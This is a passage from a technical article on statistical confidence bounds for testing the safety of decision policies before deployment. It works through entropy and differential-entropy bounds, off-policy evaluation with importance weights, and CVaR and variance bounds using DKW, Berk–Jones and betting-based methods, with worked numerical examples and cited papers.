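ln( 1 + (K − 1)/n )

The estimate also varies around its own average. Changing one run alters only two of the shares, each by 1/n, so it has little effect on the estimate. McDiarmid's inequality turns such limits on the effect of single runs into a limit on the total variation. In the form that Paninski takes from Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001), with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

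ln n · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n )

of its average. Adding the two gives a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024), which concerns how well websites can recognise a visitor's browser, builds its interval for entropy from the same two ingredients.

For K = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.095 and the variation at most 0.250. If the plug-in estimate is 5.00 nats, the true entropy is between 4.75 and 5.35 with 95% confidence, compared with a maximum of ln 1,000 = 6.91. The lower end doesn't include the shortfall, because an estimate that is too low on average only makes a lower bound more conservative. If the test is only whether entropy is above a floor, ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ), which reduces the margin to 0.225.

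The table gives these one-sided margins for 10,000 runs and different numbers of outcomes.

| Number of outcomes K | Largest possible entropy | Margin below the estimate | Margin above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.225 | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.225 | 0.321 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.225 | 0.919 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.225 | 4.84 |

Paninski notes that the limit on variation is not particularly tight. With 1,000 outcomes, a normal approximation would give a one-sided margin of at most about 0.06. But he warns that standard error bars can drastically understate the error, because they measure only how much the estimate varies. When there are many outcomes, the estimate can vary little between samples and still be far too low.

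When there are very few possible outcomes, bounding their probabilities directly works better. Policy B from earlier, which causes a disaster in 1% of runs, has an outcome entropy of 0.056. If 100 of 10,000 runs end in disaster, subtracting 0.225 from the estimated entropy gives a negative lower bound, which is vacuous because entropy can't be negative. But an exact 95% interval for the probability of disaster runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and putting its ends into the entropy formula gives an interval from 0.047 to 0.066.

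A confidence band around the CDF also gives an interval for entropy, but a poor one if there are many outcomes. The band limits cumulative probabilities, which is enough for CVaR and variance, but entropy depends on the probabilities of individual outcomes. Suppose 1,000 outcomes with numerical costs are equally common in a sample of 10,000 runs. The two-sided DKW band has a margin of 0.0136 on each side, so it contains CDFs that rise in jumps of nearly 0.028. Such a distribution puts the probability of about 28 neighbouring outcomes on one of them, and its entropy is only about 3.6. The plug-in method gives a lower bound of at least 6.6 for similar data.

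### More outcomes than runs

With 10,000 runs, the plug-in estimate cannot exceed ln 10,000 = 9.21, because the sample contains at most 10,000 different outcomes. If the policy chooses uniformly among a million outcomes, the true entropy is 13.82 and the estimate is about 9.20 in almost every sample. The shortfall of 4.6 nearly equals the limit in Paninski's formula, so the limit could not be much lower for this estimator.

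Such cases are common in practice. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, note that about half of the different words in Shakespeare's works appear only once. The usual corrections help little. The Miller–Madow correction adds the number of observed outcomes minus one, divided by 2n. Paninski calculates that when outcomes greatly outnumber runs, this reduces the shortfall by only half a nat. The jackknife, which compares the estimate with versions that each leave out one run, reduces it by one nat.

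Paninski's own estimator assigns a number to each possible count and adds these numbers up over all outcomes. The plug-in estimate is the special case that assigns −(j/n) ln(j/n) to an outcome seen j times in n samples. The average error depends on how well a polynomial with the assigned numbers as coefficients matches the curve −p ln p. The closest match has large coefficients of alternating sign, which make the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. Paninski therefore chooses the numbers to keep a bound on the combined error, from both the average error and this variation, small. With 50 samples and 200 outcomes, the estimator's largest error on a family of test distributions was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. The method also gives guaranteed limits on the error for every possible distribution, so a safety test could use it to enforce a ceiling on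 entropy.

Wu and Yang determine how much any estimator can achieve. To estimate the entropy to within ε with fixed confidence, the best estimator needs a number of runs proportional to the larger of

(ln K)²/ε² and K/(ε ln K)

With K possible outcomes, the plug-in estimate of entropy needs at least on the order of K runs. The best possible estimator reduces this by a factor of about ln K, a modest gain of about 14 times for a million outcomes. Because the result holds only up to unspecified constants, it can help a user judge whether a test is feasible but does not give a margin for the test itself.

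### Unlimited outcomes have a floor but no ceiling

In the table, the margin below the estimate does not depend on K. Paninski notes that the limit on variation holds for every distribution, including those with infinitely many outcomes. A lower bound on outcome entropy therefore exists even if nobody can list the outcomes. The bound can never exceed ln n, but it is enough to show that a policy has at least a certain amount of variety.

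If the number of possible outcomes has no known limit, no method can compute a finite upper bound on entropy from samples alone that holds with high confidence for every policy. Suppose a method computes such a bound from 10,000 runs, and for policy P the bound is almost always below some value u. Now consider a second policy that behaves like P except that, once in 200,000 runs on average, it produces one of M equally likely new outcomes. About 95% of 10,000-run samples from this policy contain none of the new outcomes and look exactly like samples from P. But the new outcomes add at least (ln M)/200,000 to the entropy, while P's own contribution shrinks only slightly. If M is large enough, the true entropy is above u, and the bound is wrong for nearly 95% of samples.

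This matters only when M is enormous, as it is for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about e^11,500 different texts of 1,000 tokens. A behaviour that occurs in 0.03% of runs has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If that behaviour were to produce uniformly random text of this length, it would add about 3.5 nats to the entropy. No method with guaranteed coverage could rule this out at 95% confidence without further assumptions. Grouping responses into a fixed list of categories before the test avoids the problem, but the result then doesn't measure variety within a category.

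For any distribution with finite entropy, the plug-in estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, but there is no general way to know when the sample is large enough. Antos and Kontoyiannis proved, as Paninski recounts, that for any estimator and any proposed rate of convergence, the error shrinks more slowly than that rate for some distribution over an infinite list of possible outcomes.

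Other properties of distributions also allow a bound on only one side. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives the example of the number of peaks in a density. Data can support the claim that a density has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three, because it could always have more that are too small to detect. Donoho's method finds the smallest value of the property among all distributions close to the data. It works when small changes to a distribution can raise the property a lot but cannot lower it much. Entropy over a list of outcomes behaves this way, because spreading a small probability over enough new outcomes can raise it without limit.

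### Continuous costs have a ceiling but no floor

When costs vary continuously, entropy takes a different form. If f is the probability density of the cost, the differential entropy is

h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Differential entropy measures how widely the probability density of the costs is spread. On a range of width r, it is at most ln r, the value for a uniform distribution, and it becomes negative when the costs are concentrated enough. Unlike the entropy of a discrete set of outcomes, it depends on the unit of measurement. Recording costs in cents instead of dollars adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so a limit on differential entropy has no meaning until the unit is fixed.

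If the range is known, data can give an upper bound. DeStefano and Learned-Miller, in *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy*, find the most spread-out distribution inside a confidence band:

1. Sort the observed costs and add the two ends of the known range.
2. At each observed cost, mark one point above and one below the empirical CDF, at a distance equal to the two-sided DKW margin.
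3. Thread a string between each pair of points, from a CDF of 0 at the smallest possible cost to a CDF of 1 at the largest, and pull it tight.
4. Calculate the entropy of the distribution whose CDF is the tight string.

The tight string consists of straight segments, so the density is constant along each. This maximises the entropy because a given amount of probability between two points has the highest entropy when it is spread evenly. If the true CDF is inside the band, its entropy is at most that of the string. Chandak and colleagues use the same construction for the upper bound on entropy in their method for whole distributions.

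For example, suppose costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the 10,000 observed costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A uniform distribution on that smaller interval has an entropy of ln 0.1 = −2.30. The band allows up to 1.36% of runs to cost more than 0.1, and the tight string spreads this probability evenly between 0.1 and 1. The resulting upper bound is −2.20, compared with 0 without any data. A ceiling on the spread of continuous costs can therefore be tested with a realistic amount of data.

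DeStefano and Learned-Miller also narrow the band. In 10,000 simulated experiments with 100 samples each, the true CDF left the DKW band much less often near the ends of the range than in the middle, so the band is wider than necessary near the ends. They replace it with a separate interval for each ordered sample and use simulation to check how often all the intervals hold simultaneously.

A lower bound fails for the opposite reason to the upper bound in the previous case. Differential entropy is −∞ if any single cost has positive probability. The band always contains the empirical CDF, which consists entirely of jumps, each giving positive probability to a single cost. Chandak and colleagues note that the lower bound is therefore typically −∞ without stronger assumptions. The true entropy is also −∞ for policies that often cost exactly 0, like several of the earlier examples, so this measure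 is useless for them.

Knowing that the costs have a density does not solve the problem. A small probability η inside a spike of width w contributes −η ln(η/w) to the entropy, which falls without limit as w shrinks. The sample may contain no cost from the spike, or one that looks like any other. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) proves more generally that, for any estimator, any number of samples and any error size, some density on the range from 0 to 1 makes the estimate almost certain to be wrong by more than that amount.

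They recover a two-sided interval by assuming a limit L on how steeply the density can rise or fall. Their estimator divides the range into bins and applies the plug-in estimate to them. With 1,000 bins, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the error is the sum of the 0.250 and 0.095 from the earlier 1,000-outcome example and an allowance for variation within bins. If L = 10, the allowance is 0.03 and the total is about 0.38 nats. They present the result as a proof of concept, not a practical tool. They also stress that data cannot confirm such assumptions, so L has to come from knowledge of the system.

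A user who wants a minimum variety of costs can avoid differential entropy by choosing bins in advance and requiring a minimum entropy for the binned costs. The lower margin is then 0.225 for 10,000 runs with any number of bins, and the bound remains valid when there are spikes or repeated costs. The minimum applies only to differences large enough to put costs in different bins, so the bin width should be the smallest difference in cost that matters to the user.

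## Can a policy be bounded before it is ever run?

Most of the bounds described so far need thousands of runs of the policy being judged. If that policy causes disasters, collecting the runs will cause them too. Off-policy methods avoid this by reusing runs of an older policy, the behaviour policy, to judge a new one, the evaluation policy. They work well when the runs are short, the user knows how probable each recorded action was, and the behaviour policy had some chance of taking any action the evaluation policy might take.

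### Importance weights

Suppose a run has two steps, and at each step the system chooses action A or action B. The behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The evaluation policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A run costs 2 if it contains one B and 10 if it contains two.

| Run | Probability, behaviour policy | Probability, evaluation policy | Importance weight | Cost | Weight × cost |
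|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 10 | 1.60 |

The importance weight ρ of a run is its probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The old runs cost 3.5 on average. When each cost is multiplied by its ρ, the average is 1.04, which is exactly the mean cost of the evaluation policy, although nobody has run that policy.

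In practice the environment is random too. A patient's body, for example, may respond differently to the same dose. The probabilities of these responses are unknown, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the division. The weight is therefore the product of the ratios at each step, where each ratio is the evaluation policy's probability of the action taken divided by the behaviour policy's. For AA this is (0.8/0.5)², or 2.56.

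The weights can only correct for runs that the behaviour policy could have produced. If it had always chosen A at the second step, the data would contain no AB or BB runs, and the average weighted cost would be 0.32 instead of 1.04. The support condition rules this out by requiring the behaviour policy to give some probability to every action the evaluation policy might take. The evaluation policy doesn't have to give probability to every action the behaviour policy might take. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a policy requires data only about the situations and actions that occur in its own runs, whereas finding the best policy also requires data about the best policy's runs.

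The average weight is a partial check, because it should be close to 1. In the case without AB and BB runs, it would be 0.8, the share of the evaluation policy's runs that the data can represent. But if the missing action leads to a disaster and the evaluation policy would take it in only 0.1% of runs, the average weight would be 0.999, which is indistinguishable from 1 in most samples.

### Right mean, wrong variance

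The variance of the weighted costs can differ from the variance of the evaluation policy's costs. In the example, the weighted costs have a variance of 0.38, but the true variance under the evaluation policy is 4.20. A test that used the variance of the weighted costs could pass a policy whose true variance is eleven times higher than the test's figure.

The error can also go in the other direction. In an example from Chandak and colleagues' paper on variance estimation, the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions with outcomes 1 and 0. The evaluation policy always chooses the first action, so its variance is 0. The weighted outcomes, however, are 2 or 0 with equal probability, so their variance is 1. Multiplying each outcome by ρ corrects the mean, but squaring the weighted outcomes multiplies the squared outcomes by ρ² instead of the single ρ needed to correct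 their mean.

A better estimator weights each squared deviation from the estimated mean. It converges to the right answer as data accumulate, but it is biased in small samples because the estimated mean is computed from the same weights. With two runs of the coin-toss example, its expected value is 1 instead of 0.

Chandak and colleagues remove the bias by writing the variance as E[ρX²] − (E[ρX])². They estimate the first term with an ordinary weighted average. For the second, they split the runs in half, estimate the mean from each half, and multiply the two estimates. The halves are independent, so the product is correct on average, and no weight is multiplied by itself. With two runs of the coin-toss example, the four equally probable samples give estimates of −2, 1, 1 and 0, which average to the true variance of 0. A variance can't be negative, but replacing negative estimates with zero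 would bring back a bias by raising the average to 0.5.

Chandak and colleagues also reduce the noise in the weights, using what they call coupled-decision importance sampling. If costs arise step by step, the cost at the first step does not depend on later actions, so it can be weighted by the first step's weight alone. Suppose choosing B first costs 2 immediately. The full weights of the runs that begin with B are 0.64 and 0.16. Using 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for both gives the same average with less variation. Squaring the total cost produces products of costs at two steps, and each product requires the weights only up to the later step. This reduces the noise from costs early in a run, but the cost of a disaster at the last step must still be multiplied by the weight of the whole run.

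A safety test needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. Their bound combines an upper bound on E[ρX²] with a lower bound on E[ρX], as in the earlier section on variance. The fixed-centre method from that section also works here. For any c chosen in advance, E[ρ(X − c)²] is at least the variance, so an upper bound on this one weighted mean is also an upper bound on the variance. With c = 1 the weighted mean is 4.2, which is the true variance of 4.1984 plus 0.0016, the squared distance between c and the true mean of 1.04.

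### The long tail of the weights

Importance weights multiply from step to step, so they can become enormous. If the behaviour policy gave each recorded action a probability of about 0.1 and the evaluation policy is certain to take it, each step multiplies the weight by about 10, and after ten steps the weight is about 10¹⁰. For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05 would add a margin of about 120 million.

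Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a simple remedy for lower bounds on the mean in 2015. Weighted costs are never negative, so their long tail is on the high side. Capping the weighted costs removes this tail and keeps a lower bound valid, as with the cap on policy entropy earlier. The cap must be independent of the data used for the bound, so they choose it using a separate 5% of the runs.

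As before, a cap does not work for an upper bound. Chandak and colleagues solve the problem by moving the long tail to the other side. The average weight is exactly 1, so for the largest possible cost b,

E[ρX] = b + E[ρ(X − b)]

The quantity ρ(X − b) is never positive, and its long tail is on the low side. Cutting off that tail never lowers the mean, so an upper bound on the mean after the cut is also an upper bound on the original mean.

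In the two-step example, b is 10, and the shifted values are −25.6 for AA, −5.12 for AB and BA, and 0 for BB. Their average is −8.96, and adding 10 gives 1.04 again. Clipping values below −10 to −10 reduces the range from 25.6 to 10 but raises the result to 4.94. This changes only AA, which has zero cost and the largest weight. Good runs like AA are the evidence that the evaluation policy is safe, so severe clipping leaves an upper bound close to b.

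Chandak and colleagues tested their intervals for the variance on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a 4 × 4 grid with partly random movements, using 100 trials and δ = 0.05. As noted earlier, the guaranteed intervals were conservative in these tests, and the tighter bootstrap intervals sometimes failed too often.

These problems were mild. Each recommender run was a single decision, and each diabetes run effectively was too, because the policy only set the parameters of an insulin calculator for the day. Coupled-decision weights therefore mattered only in the grid. In the recommender and the grid, the behaviour policy was also an equal mixture of the evaluation policy and random choice, so no single step could multiply the weight by more than 2.

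### A band for the whole distribution

The second 2021 paper by Chandak and colleagues presents the universal off-policy estimator (UnO), which applies the weights to the CDF:

F̂(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ · 1{Xᵢ ≤ v}

Here 1{Xᵢ ≤ v} is 1 if run i costs at most v and 0 otherwise. For any fixed v, the estimate is a weighted mean, so it is correct on average. In the two-step example, its expected value at v = 2 is (2.56 + 0.64 + 0.64)/4 = 0.96, which is the evaluation policy's true probability of a cost of 2 or less.

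The DKW inequality does not give a band around this curve. The steps have unequal heights, they need not add up to 1, and the runs may come from several behaviour policies. Dividing by the total weight makes the curve end at 1 but introduces a bias. With a single run, for instance, the weight cancels and the result describes the behaviour policy. UnO builds its band another way:

1. Set aside 5% of the runs and use them to choose a few costs, called key points, and a share of δ for each. The experiments used log n key points, or about nine for 10,000 runs.
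2. At each key point, bound F(v) from above and below with the remaining runs, using a method for weighted means.
3. Join the bounds. A CDF never falls, so a lower bound at one key point also holds at every higher cost, and an upper bound also holds at every lower cost. The result is two staircases with the true CDF between them.
4. For each quantity of interest, find the worst CDF between the staircases.

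The worst-case CDF for each measure has the same shape as in the on-policy bands described earlier. For CVaR, it is the lower staircase. For variance, it follows the upper staircase at low costs, then stays flat until it meets the lower one and follows that. For an upper bound on entropy, it follows the path of a string pulled tight between the two staircases.

The shares of δ add up to at most δ, so the probability that any key-point interval fails is at most δ. If none fails, all bounds taken from the band hold at once, as they do on-policy, so a user can decide which quantities to examine after seeing the band. If only one quantity matters, the key points can be chosen in the first step to tighten its bound, for example by concentrating them in the tail.

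Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials on versions of the same three problems. UnO's guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a specialised method, and its variance bounds needed a tenth of the data that the group's earlier method did, as mentioned above. Each specialised bound was given only a quarter of δ, so that the bounds on all four quantities would hold together. This was a small disadvantage, since quartering δ raises the amount of data needed by less than half. Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference on variance to the squared mean in their earlier method, which in effect counts the weights twice. UnO's bounds on CVaR and variance still needed more data than its bounds on the median. Bootstrap versions were much tighter, but they have only approximate coverage and must be calculated separately for each quantity.

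UnO evaluates a policy already proposed, and its designers leave using it to improve policies to future work. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) do train policies with off-policy data in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*. They calculate how many runs are enough for an update to keep a safe policy safe with a chosen probability, but their constraints limit expected costs.

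### Weighting only the tail

One can also weight the runs that exceed a threshold instead of those that stay below it. The two are equivalent on-policy, where the shares add up to 1, but off-policy the shares add up to the average weight, which varies from sample to sample. The noise in the weighted CDF is greatest where the CDF is close to 1, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, and for costs this is the tail that matters.

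In the two-step example, weighting the runs that cost more than 2 gives a tighter CVaR bound than weighting the rest. Suppose 10,000 runs match the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly, with α = δ = 0.05, and the empirical Bernstein bound is used with a largest weight of 2.56. Weighting the runs that cost at most 2 gives F(2) ≥ 0.932. Up to 6.8% of runs might then cost 10, which is more than the 5% tail, so the CVaR bound is a vacuous 10. Weighting the runs that cost more than 2 shows that they make up at most 4.4% of runs, which lowers the CVaR bound to 9.05. The true value is 8.4. The fixed-x route for CVaR has the same advantage, because the excess above x is zero for every run outside the tail.

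Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, turn this observation into a theorem for one-step decisions, such as which language model should answer a request. The user wants to show that at most a fraction α of requests exceed a budget. Let W be the largest possible weight, K the number of candidate policies, and γ the amount by which the safe candidate's true exceedance probability is below α. On the family of problems they study, the number of records needed grows in proportion to

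- W α ln(K/δ)/γ² with full records, and
- W (1 − α) ln(K/δ)/γ² if only the weighted indicators of staying within budget remain.

At α = 0.01 the second is 99 times the first, because a weighted indicator is zero whenever a request exceeds the budget, whichever action caused it. The reduced data therefore lacks the labels of the rare failures, which are the informative records, and no analysis of that data can recover them.

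The repair requires the operator to store only two more numbers for each candidate: the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. Subtracting the stored within-budget sums from these gives the same sums for the failures, which are enough to compute the better bound. In the paper's simulations, when γ was half of α, the amount of data required grew like 1/α² without the extra sums and like 1/α with them. On RouterBench, a set of tests for systems that choose between language models, the repair changed which system the method would deploy from the same number of records.

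The theorem describes how the required sample size grows, not its actual value. With ten candidates, W = 10, α = 0.01, γ = 0.005, δ = 0.05 and a 90% chance of certifying the safe candidate, it puts the number of full records needed between about 600 and 770,000. The certificate limits only how often costs exceed the budget, so it bounds VaR but not CVaR.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) develops conformal off-policy prediction, a related method for one-step decisions. It gives a range for the outcome in a particular situation, such as that of one patient, whereas a bound on the CVaR of all outcomes is the same for every patient. With finite data, the guarantee for this range holds on average over situations, but not necessarily in each one, which would require unlimited data.

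### Adding a model

A model that predicts outcomes can reduce the reliance on weights. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) introduced a doubly robust estimate of the CDF for one-step decisions. It starts with the model's prediction for the evaluation policy, then adds a weighted correction:

ρ × ( 1{X ≤ v} − the model's probability that X ≤ v, given the situation and the action taken )

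The corrections average to zero if the model is right, and they remove its bias if the model is wrong but the weights are right. The weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full indicators, so a good model makes the estimate less noisy.

Huang and colleagues extended this to runs with many steps. Their method derives the distribution of the total cost from one situation using the immediate cost and the distribution from the next situation. On benchmark problems, their estimates of the CDF and of risk had much lower error and variance than estimates from weights alone. If the model is correct, the variance is the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate.

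They also use the error in the estimated CDF to bound the errors in other quantities. If the estimated CDF is within ε of the true one everywhere and costs span a range D, the error is at most Dε for the mean, Dε/α for CVaR and 3D²ε for variance. With D = 1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, these bounds are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.03. No such rule exists for VaR, because a tiny error where the CDF is nearly flat can change the VaR greatly.

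Using a model helps a safety test less than it helps an estimate. A bound with guaranteed coverage must hold even if the model is wrong, so it must still allow for a large importance weight multiplying a large model error.

### Long runs

Suppose the evaluation policy always takes one action in each situation, and the behaviour policy takes the same action 90% of the time. Any run in which the behaviour policy takes a different action even once has a weight of zero. After 50 steps, 0.5% of runs are still usable, each with a weight of 194, so 10,000 runs yield about 52 usable ones. After 200 steps, the chance that a run is usable is less than one in a billion.

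This exponential loss affects every method based on whole-run weights. Huang and colleagues show that the error of the weighted CDF is roughly proportional to √(E[ρ²]/n), where E[ρ²] is averaged over runs of the behaviour policy. In the example, E[ρ²] is 194 after 50 steps and 1.4 billion after 200. Huang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Chandak and colleagues add that the loss may be unavoidable when what happens next depends on more than the current situation.

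If the current situation contains everything relevant, a method can learn what each action leads to and chain the results together, without multiplying weights over the whole run. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to estimate the whole distribution this way. According to the paper's analysis, this takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. However, the result only concerns the accuracy of the estimate, and a safety test also needs an error margin that can be calculated.

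Bounds are still weakest in the tail, which CVaR depends on. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that confidence bounds on such estimates depend on the inverse of the probability density, so they become extremely wide where outcomes are rare.

Another option is to evaluate the policy in a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) samples selected pairs of situation and action instead of complete runs, then combines the results backwards from the last step to estimate a fixed policy's CVaR. The method works with a finite list of situations and rounds total outcomes to a grid. The rounding error can be as large as the number of steps times the grid spacing, so long runs need a fine grid. The method also needs new samples, so old records alone are not enough.

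### Unknown behaviour probabilities

The weights depend only on the probability of each action taken, not on the whole behaviour policy, and an automated system can record these probabilities as it acts. When people made the decisions, the probabilities are unknown. The user can estimate them from the data, but this makes the weights slightly wrong, so the weighted means are no longer correct on average. Chandak and colleagues conclude that UnO then loses its guaranteed coverage. It can still produce estimates and approximate bootstrap intervals, which converge to the right answer if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions.

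Even unlimited data may give the wrong answer if the records leave something out. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 90% of them and to 10% of the others, but the records do not show who was severely ill. A new policy would give the drug to nobody. Going without it has a cost of 20 for a severely ill patient and 0 for anyone else, so the policy's true mean cost is 10. In the records, half of all patients went without the drug, so each untreated patient gets an estimated weight of 2. Only 5% of patients were both severely ill and untreated, so the estimated mean cost is 2 × 0.05 × 20 = 2.

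With the true probabilities, each severely ill untreated patient would have a weight of 10, and the estimate would be 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10, the correct value. Evaluating the policy does not require knowing who was severely ill, as long as someone recorded the probability of each decision when it was made.

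## Why are the bounds so loose, and what tightens them?

Some of the looseness comes from the data and some from the method. Ten thousand runs contain little information about an event that happens once in ten thousand runs, so every valid bound has to allow for such events. Many methods give bounds much looser than this requires, and better methods can remove most of the excess.

### The floor under every bound

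Suppose all n runs cost 0, and no run can cost more than b. Now imagine a policy that costs b with probability p, where p is at most α, and otherwise costs 0. Its CVaR is pb/α, and the chance that n of its runs all cost 0 is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is above δ, a method that reports less than pb/α after n free runs would be wrong too often for this policy. The chance falls to δ when p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about ln(1/δ)/n. After n runs without a loss, any valid upper bound on the CVaR must therefore be at least about

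b ln(1/δ) / (αn)

For n = 10,000 and α = δ = 0.05, this floor is 0.006b. The DKW route gave 0.245b for the same data, or 41 times the floor. Brown's bound was 34 times the floor, the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues was four times, and the fixed-x route with the empirical Bernstein bound was about three times.

A bound can reach the floor. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound a robot's probability of failure with a rule analogous to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. They note that no method without added randomness can improve on it. After n runs without a failure, the bound is exactly 1 − δ^(1/n). Multiplying this by b, the cost assigned to every failure, and dividing by α gives the floor. But this treats every run with a positive cost as if its cost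 were b, so it works well only if such runs are rare or nearly all have cost b.

### Without a limit on costs, there is no bound

The floor is proportional to b, so it becomes infinite if b is unknown. Bahadur and Savage proved a general version of this in 1956, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a modern statement. If an interval contains the mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean, then for any distribution it also contains any given number y with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a 95% interval for a policy with an average cost of 1 would have to include a million at least 95% of the time.

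The proof resembles the earlier argument about entropy with unlimited outcomes. Adding a tiny chance of an enormous cost or gain can move a policy's mean to any number y, but n runs of the altered policy almost always look like runs of the original. The interval must usually contain y when the runs come from the altered policy, so it must usually contain y when they come from the original.

Knowing that costs are never negative does not help to bound their mean from above, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The CVaR is never below the mean, so any upper bound on the CVaR would also bound the mean, and is impossible for the same reason. Lower bounds are still possible. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests that assume only non-negative values and allow even infinite variance. Such tests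 can show that a mean cost is too high, but not that it is low enough.

As shown earlier for the fixed-x route, a known limit on a moment can replace b. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) shows that some such limit is necessary, because without one, a test of whether the mean is zero can detect a nonzero mean no more often than its permitted false-positive rate. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses moment conditions to build intervals that are valid at every sample size and approach the usual normal-based intervals as data accumulate.

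### Bands that narrow in the tail

The DKW band has the same width everywhere, but the empirical CDF is more accurate in the tails than at the median. Where the true CDF is F, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(F(1 − F)/n). With 10,000 runs, this is 0.005 at the median, 0.0022 at F = 0.95 and 0.0003 at F = 0.999. The DKW margin of 0.0122 is reasonable at the median, but it is about forty times the standard deviation at F = 0.999. A CVaR test uses only the upper end of the curve, where the margin is largest relative to the error.

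The Berk–Jones band, based on a statistic from 1979, adjusts its width to this error. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses the band to bound VaR, CVaR and other measures of loss.

1. Sort the costs from smallest to largest. For a continuous distribution, the true CDF at the i-th smallest cost behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If costs can repeat, the CDF there is at least as large.
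2. The i-th smallest uniform number has a known distribution, Beta(i, n − i + 1). For each i, find the value that it falls below with some small probability s.
3. Choose s so that all n of these lower limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Turn these limits into a CVaR bound as in the DKW route.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) uses the same template to describe the DKW-style and Berk–Jones bands. The DKW-style band compares the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers directly with i/n, while the Berk–Jones band compares it with that number's Beta distribution.

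For 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, s is roughly 0.0006. The margin is about 0.016 in the middle of the distribution, which is wider than the DKW margin, but only about 0.007 at F = 0.95 and 0.0007 at the largest observed cost. For the flawless record, this gives a CVaR bound of about 0.015b instead of 0.245b. In the earlier example with losses of 10 and 50 and a sample CVaR of 26, the bound falls from 48.0 to about 31. That bound is nearly the same as the one from the fixed-x route with the empirical Bernstein bound, and the user does not have to choose x.

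Snell and colleagues tighten the band further by ignoring the smallest costs, which do not affect the tail. But the user must decide which part of the distribution matters before seeing the data. In the example, this truncation lowers the bound only to about 30.

The experiment tested the bands on an image-labelling system with 500 images. The loss ranged from 0 to 1, and the tail was the worst 10%. The system had 500 candidate settings, and δ = 0.05 was divided equally among them. The table gives the average bound over 1,000 trials and the CVaR on separate test images.

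| Band | Upper bound on CVaR | CVaR on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform width (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The first result follows almost directly from the DKW margin, which is 0.096 with 500 images and a failure probability of 0.0001. The bound therefore assumes a loss of 1 for 96% of the tail. The better bands still give bounds about twice the actual CVaR. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because with 500 images at that confidence, the CVaR bound can't go below 0.18 even if every image has zero loss.

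Another part of the looseness comes from covering the whole CDF, which lets users choose the risk measure afterwards. In their tests with one fixed setting, the true CDF left the uniform and Berk–Jones bands in 2% to 4.3% of trials, compared with the permitted 5%. But the bound on the quantity of interest was wrong in at most 0.5% of trials, because an error elsewhere on the curve often has no effect on it.

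A user who needs only one number can sometimes get a tighter bound. For VaR, Vincent and colleagues apply the binomial distribution to a single sorted cost. With 10,000 runs and α = 0.05, this bounds the VaR by the 464th largest cost, while the DKW inequality gives a looser bound, the 378th largest. For CVaR, they still use the DKW-based bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller.

### Bounding a mean by betting

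The fixed-x route turns the CVaR into a mean, so any tighter bound on a mean also tightens the CVaR bound. The best recent bounds use a betting argument. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, an upper bound on the mean works like this:

1. Pick a possible value m of the mean and start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each run, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m), using only earlier runs.
3. After the run, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(m − X). The wealth grows if X is below m and shrinks if it is above.
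4. Reject m if the wealth reaches 1/δ. The upper bound is the largest m that survives.

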